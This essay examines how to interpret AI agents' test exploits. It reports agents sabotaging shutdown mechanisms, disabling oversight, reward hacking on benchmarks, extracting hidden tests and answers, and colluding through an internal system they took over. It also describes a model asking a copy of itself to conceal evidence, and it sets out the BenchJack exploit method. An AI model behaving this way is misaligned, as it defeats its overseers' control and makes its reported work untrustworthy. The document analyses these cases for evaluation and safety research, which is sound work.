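A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new compound, though she may just have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who at first believed such claims, raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, reviewed the recordings systematically, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as von Osten had prompted his horse. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated demands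 for an orange. He seemed to have learned that a stream of signs for things he wanted would eventually bring them, which Summerfield and colleagues liken to reward hacking.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, few control conditions, and no clear statement of what would count against the hypothesis. In one well-known experiment, researchers told the model that nothing mattered except its goal and that it must succeed "at all costs", then found that it sometimes disabled oversight to do so. This is evidence that the model is capable of disabling oversight when given such an instruction, but little evidence of its propensity, meaning what it tends to do without one. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they consider the risk serious.

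Their criticism is fair to the experiments they discuss, but it applies less well to the newer evidence. Nim's trainers prompted the behaviour they hoped to see, whereas the instructions in *ImpossibleBench* and in OpenAI's cybersecurity test forbade it. *ImpossibleBench* also defines success without relying on an observer's interpretation, which the ape studies did not. Nobody staged the attack on Hugging Face to find out whether agents would misbehave. The warning about language applies better. Agents on the message board wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" when they found each other, which a reader can easily take for excitement, but models trained on human text would write this way whether or not they were excited.

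A dispute about shutdown shows how a control can change the interpretation of a result. Researchers gave models maths problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when the prompt told them to allow it, and the researchers discussed this in terms of self-preservation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated the same behaviour and found that much of it came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. A model with ten problems to solve and a shutdown coming has conflicting instructions. If it prioritises the problems, it will interfere with the shutdown even if it has no goal of self-preservation.

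Gupta and colleagues list four processes that can produce the same behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a learned rule such as "finish the task", and pursuing a real internal goal. They rightly want experiments that separate these, because the explanations predict different results. Clearer instructions should prevent the behaviour if the model misunderstood, and a legitimate way to end the task should prevent it if the model is applying a rule about finishing. Neither should have much effect if the model has an internal goal of staying switched on.

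One reply is that ambiguity can't account for everything. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted the shutdown experiment, added a more realistic version and compared five models across these and other scenarios. Of these models, o3 showed reward hacking-like behavior by far the most, often after being told not to. But the study used a single prompt to another language model to judge the results, and such judgements can be unstable. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

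The *ImpossibleBench* figures are a better reply, and they support both sides. On short problems, a clear instruction almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect. It did not do so on software repairs, so confusion about the instructions was only part of the cause. Letting GPT-5 hand the task back to a person did help there, which suggests that pressure to finish caused most of the remaining cheating. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, for unclear reasons.

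### Evidence about lasting goals

An agent can be skilled and know that it is breaking a rule without having a goal that lasts beyond the task. To show a lasting goal, researchers need more than a single exploit. They need to find the agent pursuing the same end in different tasks, under different instructions, and when doing so brings no immediate benefit.

A few results provide some evidence for this. Rogero describes a 2026 study in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested it where those preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and more so as its training progressed. That looks like a general tendency to do whatever will score well, not just a collection of separate tricks.

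Anthropic found that a model which learned to reward hack in training also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. These other behaviors increased less when the training prompts said that reward hacking was acceptable. The same exploits could earn reward either way, so the permission must account for the difference. The model seems to learn something about breaking rules when the exploit is forbidden, but mostly just the exploit when it is permitted. Why this works is not well understood, and other researchers have found gaps in the method. It would make no sense to try it on the boat agent, which had no prompts to interpret.

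The evidence from the Hugging Face agents is mixed. They worked for days and recruited newcomers, and some gave up their own chance of a good score, which an agent seeking only its own reward would not do. But all this effort was aimed at passing one particular benchmark. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed altering their records always meant to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people. They also did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which any human investigator would read. Agents with a secret long-term plan would presumably have been more careful. The investigation did not cover what the agents would have done in other circumstances, so it can't rule out such a plan.

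### What happens when people just patch the hole

When Sims's creatures toppled over, he changed how he measured them and ran the search again. That was the right response, because the old exploit no longer raised the score and the new search retained no information about it. Responding to a language-model agent's exploit the same way can have much worse consequences.

Rogero recounts what happened at OpenAI before the break-in, drawing on a talk by two of the company's staff. For more than two months, models in training had used an internal software system to pass messages to each other, and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July, then revoked the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, agents found a new way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

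The repair removed one route but left the agents with the ability to look for others and whatever they had learned from the successful exploits. Rogero argues that continuing the training reinforced cooperative exploit-seeking. He doesn't show that OpenAI mistook the behaviour for a glitch, and the company may have understood it but misjudged how soon it would return. Still, its response suited a glitch. There was some warning. METR had reviewed the leading companies' internal agents earlier that year, and its *Progress Report March* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

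The benchmark was faulty, as a defender of the glitch reading could point out, and the fault is worth fixing. If the tasks had been solvable, many of these agents would have had no reason to look for a way around them. But people often give agents impossible tasks without meaning to, and when a customer's request can't be met, the agent needs to say so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, based on the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra is much more capable than Sol, and OpenAI reports that it scored 100 percent on a separate test of exploiting software. If both results hold outside the company's own tests, Astra breaks the rule less often because it is less inclined to, not because it is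 less able to.

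## Measuring and reporting capability when exploits occur

When an agent exploits a test, the evaluators have to decide how to interpret its score. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, a few weeks before agents running on that model joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's estimate of the model's ability was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the exploits.

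### Failure, success or no data

The hours measure how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. It is easy to mistake this for the time an agent can work unattended. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

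P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) uses the same curve to find the horizon for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts at one-hour tasks and 50 at 16-hour tasks. On the short tasks, it succeeds legitimately in 40 attempts and fails in 10. On the long tasks, it succeeds legitimately in 4 attempts, fails in 16, and exploits a flaw in the test in the other 30.

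| Exploit runs count as | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80% | 8% | 2.7 hours |
| Nothing (excluded) | 80% | 20% | 4 hours |
| Successes | 80% | 68% | about 440 hours |

The agent behaved the same way in every row. The last estimate is so high because success hardly falls between the two task lengths, so the curve only reaches one half far beyond the longest task.

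Counting an exploit as a failure treats the agent as unable to do the task, although it may only have found a quicker way to get points. Excluding the run assumes the agent would have done about as well on that attempt as on its runs without exploits, which overestimates its ability if it mostly exploits tests when it is stuck. Counting the run as a success measures the agent's ability to get points, which is rarely what people want to know.

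METR normally counts exploits as failures, but it has published the alternatives for some models:

| Model | Exploits count as failures | Exploit runs excluded | Exploits count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | about 2 h 45 min | – | about 3 h 48 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 h | 71 h | over 270 h |

For Codex-Max, METR confirmed exploits in 14 of 385 runs, about 4 percent. Re-scoring those runs cut the model's estimated time horizon by more than a quarter. A few runs can change the estimate this much when few tasks are near the model's horizon. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the task set for having only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR has added tasks since the original study, but it warns that estimates above 16 hours are still unreliable.

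Faulty tasks can also make a model look worse than it is. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have, and leaving them out raised the estimate for Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. An evaluator who removes the exploits but keeps the broken tasks will underrate the model. METR cautions that leaving out the seven tasks also biases the estimate, because it looked for faults only in failed runs.

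Sol was much harder to score. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve. For the estimate of 11.3 hours, the 95 percent range is 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the exploits, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the range widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

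METR relied instead on Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research. This approach is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores and also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Publishing all three figures lets readers see how much depends on the scoring rule. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) reported them all and warned that the evaluation does not establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work. Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, is blunter but fair, except that it attributes the cheating to the model alone. METR thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. No scoring rule can show whether Sol could have done the exploited tasks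 honestly. Evaluators would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks to find out.

### Finding the exploit runs

Evaluators can only re-score the exploits they know about. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers first checked the abnormally high scores of OpenAI's o3, as a check of Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer should have done with that system's scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found exploits. This turned up far more reward hacking, because many attempts had failed and so produced no high score. Looking for high scores also doesn't work on tasks that are marked only pass or fail, since an exploit gets the same mark as an honest pass.

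METR used GPT-5 to screen Codex-Max's runs for exploits. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers judged that 14 of these contained real exploits. The same screen caught 95 percent of a set of exploits METR had already found in other models, but it may do worse on new kinds of exploit, which such a set can't include.

*OWE-Bench* reports an audit in which language models read every run and people then checked each counted finding by hand. The audit also counted attempts that the agent later reversed or that a safeguard blocked, which matter for judging what an agent tends to do even though they add nothing to its score. It excluded 11 borderline cases, such as one in which an agent took development measurements through an edited copy of a checker. The released data list these cases, so readers who would draw the line elsewhere can recount.

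Finding few exploits is not always reassuring. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake.

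### Full marks without doing the work

Benchmark designers can look for loopholes before any model takes their test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Hao Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to do this. (Hao Wang is not the Wang of the KataGo study.) BenchJack examines how a benchmark awards points, then tries to get the highest score without solving any of the tasks.

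BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of ten popular agent benchmarks, which include tasks such as repairing software and using websites. On nine of them, it got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. It found 219 flaws. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could reach them. Others let the agent alter the environment that produced its grade, or gave credit for the right keywords.

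These results don't mean that most published scores are false, because BenchJack was looking for exploits rather than trying to do the task as an ordinary agent would. But some published scores have been inflated. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own records of later changes. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61 percent. They also cite an internal OpenAI audit of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark. More than half of those tasks had flawed tests that could pass an incorrect solution.

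Finding 219 flaws took skill in reading and attacking software, but using an exploit somebody has already written takes almost none. A perfect score on one of these benchmarks could therefore come from a very capable agent or from a short script.

The researchers also ran BenchJack repeatedly on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, patching what it found after each run. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly all to below 10 percent, and two of the benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds. Another attacker might still find exploits, as new adversaries did against each improved version of KataGo. For designers who prefer to check by hand, the researchers provide a list of 30 yes-or-no questions. An easier first step is to submit a program that does nothing and check its score.

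### Construct validity

A benchmark without loopholes can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea using intelligence as an example. If a benchmark has high construct validity as a measure of intelligence, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. Without high construct validity, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

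Researchers reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and concluded that designers of new benchmarks need better practices and reporting standards. Gupta and colleagues looked up the nine safety benchmarks in the review's published data. Four had no definition of what they were meant to measure, and eight had no human results for comparison.

The score in CoastRunners had poor construct validity as a measure of racing, though it measured point collection well. Validity can also be poor when nobody exploits anything. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified patches written by recent agents. The patches did pass the tests, but many people read the score as the share of problems that an agent can fix to a professional standard.

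Psychologists have long used two checks on validity. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. METR did a similar but less formal check when it compared Sol's time horizon with the model's other results and found no sign of a large jump.

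A claim of general intelligence needs results from several fields, because an agent can do well in one and fail in another. METR notes in its report on Codex-Max that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems while making "catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine".

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state what level of evidence they have. They distinguish three, which call for different kinds of study:

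| Level | What researchers can claim | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | In this setting, judged in this way, the behaviour occurs at a certain rate | A measurable definition, and counts |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a certain effect in realistic use | Varied prompts, users and settings, and usually human participants if the effect is on people |
| Causal | A particular cause produces the behaviour | Experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations |

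The footage of the boat in the lagoon is behavioural evidence. The experiment in which people accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound convincing bears on a functional claim, because it measured an effect on people. Researchers would need causal evidence, such as the result of a perturbation test, to show that the boat circles because it has a model of when the targets return.

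Researchers don't have to go through the levels in order. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Gupta and colleagues offer as an example to follow, found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to make language models refuse harmful requests. When they removed it, the refusals disappeared and the models' general abilities stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the pattern causes refusals, and they didn't first have to show that refusals have large effects in the world.

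Gupta and colleagues think behavioural evidence is often enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating it further. They say functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting the model's use, and they would want causal evidence for an argument that a system will stay safe in new conditions. They object that readers often take a word like "deception" as a causal claim about intent when the study only counted certain outputs.

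Even counts of how often a model misbehaves can be unreliable. Some models trained on a narrow set of bad examples start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To measure it, they usually have another language model score each answer, then use a cut-off to decide which answers count as harmful. Gupta and colleagues got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent for the same set of answers, depending only on which model judged, how they combined its scores, and whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted. Two teams could therefore report rates that differ more than threefold for models that behave identically.

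The team also trained a small model on odd but harmless material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9 percent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5 percent after training on toilet humour. A similar rate in a model trained on bad examples might therefore have little to do with what made those examples bad. Checking the judge against people doesn't solve every problem either. On one deception benchmark, the judge's reported agreement with human raters was 97.1 percent, yet 18 percent of the scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone.

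The same precautions apply to counting exploits. A report that "the model cheated in 10 percent of runs" means little until readers know what counted as cheating and who or what decided.

### Should writers use mental-state words?

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to avoid "unwarranted mentalistic language", partly because the press covers studies of AI scheming in lurid terms and the studies can influence policy. Gupta and colleagues worry that calling a behaviour "deception" can lead researchers themselves to assume intent, and that two papers on deception may have measured different things. Freire and colleagues add that grammar contributes to the problem, because a verb like "says" presents its subject as a speaker who means something. They favour describing the specific capacities a system has demonstrated.

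Changing the wording barely affected people's opinions of AI in experiments by Inie and Hou, so the fear that such words mislead the public has less support than one might expect. The effect on research seems a better reason to use them sparingly. Someone who has already written that the boat "wanted" the points has an explanation, and may not think to test it by moving the targets.

Dennett argues, by contrast, that we should describe a system in terms of beliefs and desires when this predicts its behaviour better than any alternative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Saying that they believed the check existed explains this briefly, and implies that good evidence to the contrary would have changed what they did. Nobody could practically derive that prediction from the network's parameters, and calling the behaviour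 "a glitch in the benchmark" doesn't provide it.

Ordinary words can also convey danger more quickly. Gupta and colleagues concede that technical language can obscure urgent risks, and that familiar concepts help researchers decide what to look for. They also accept that pursuing goals may not be uniquely human, in which case calling it "anthropomorphic" assumes the answer. Some researchers go further and argue that possible catastrophes justify acting on weak evidence. They point out that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that people may sometimes need to act on uncertain evidence but should not describe it as settled.

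The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Gupta and colleagues would keep words like "deception" and have each study define them. A study might define deception as making false statements that increase reward while having access to the correct information. METR's report on Sol defines "cheating" as improving a result by exploiting bugs or using strategies that the task disallows. Readers can apply that definition without deciding what Sol intended.

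A mental-state word is reasonable when it predicts behaviour that researchers then observe. Saying that GPT-5 knew which solutions its instructions forbade meets this standard, at least on short programming problems. Nobody has tested a comparable prediction about the boat. Dismissive descriptions such as "it was only a glitch" and "it is just matching patterns" also need support, because they too are claims about causes.

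### What an exploit report should state

Most of the misreadings of exploits came from missing information, and a few sentences could have supplied it. A report should state:

- how many attempts the system made, including those in training, and how often the finished system can repeat the exploit;
- what people contributed, such as hints, tools or steps that they carried out themselves;
- how somebody chose the example, and whether it was typical or the best of many;
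- what happened when researchers changed the conditions with learning switched off, or that nobody tried this;
- which claim the evidence supports: that the system found the exploit, that it understood it, or that it can do other things.

For a language-model agent, the report should also quote the instructions, because readers can't otherwise judge whether the agent broke them.

An exaggerated account of the Q*bert exploit might read:

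> An AI has mastered Q*bert and uncovered a secret that human players missed for decades.

A better version would be:

Researchers trained networks to play Q*bert by making random changes to them and favouring those that scored well. In one of three training runs, the network learned to trigger a bug worth almost a million points. It apparently did so in about 8 of 30 test games and scored low in the rest. The researchers did not test it on an altered version of the game. The result shows that this kind of search can find an unknown bug, but not that the network understood the bug.

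The exaggerated version misleads mainly by leaving out the failures.

A dismissive account of Sol's result might read:

> GPT-5.6 Sol only did well because the tests were full of bugs.

This could become:

When METR counted Sol's exploits as failures, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 11 hours long, with a likely range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the exploits as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what the tests can measure reliably. In some exploit runs, Sol uncovered hidden tests or extracted the expected answer. Those runs show skill at finding weaknesses in software, but they don't show whether Sol could have done the tasks properly.
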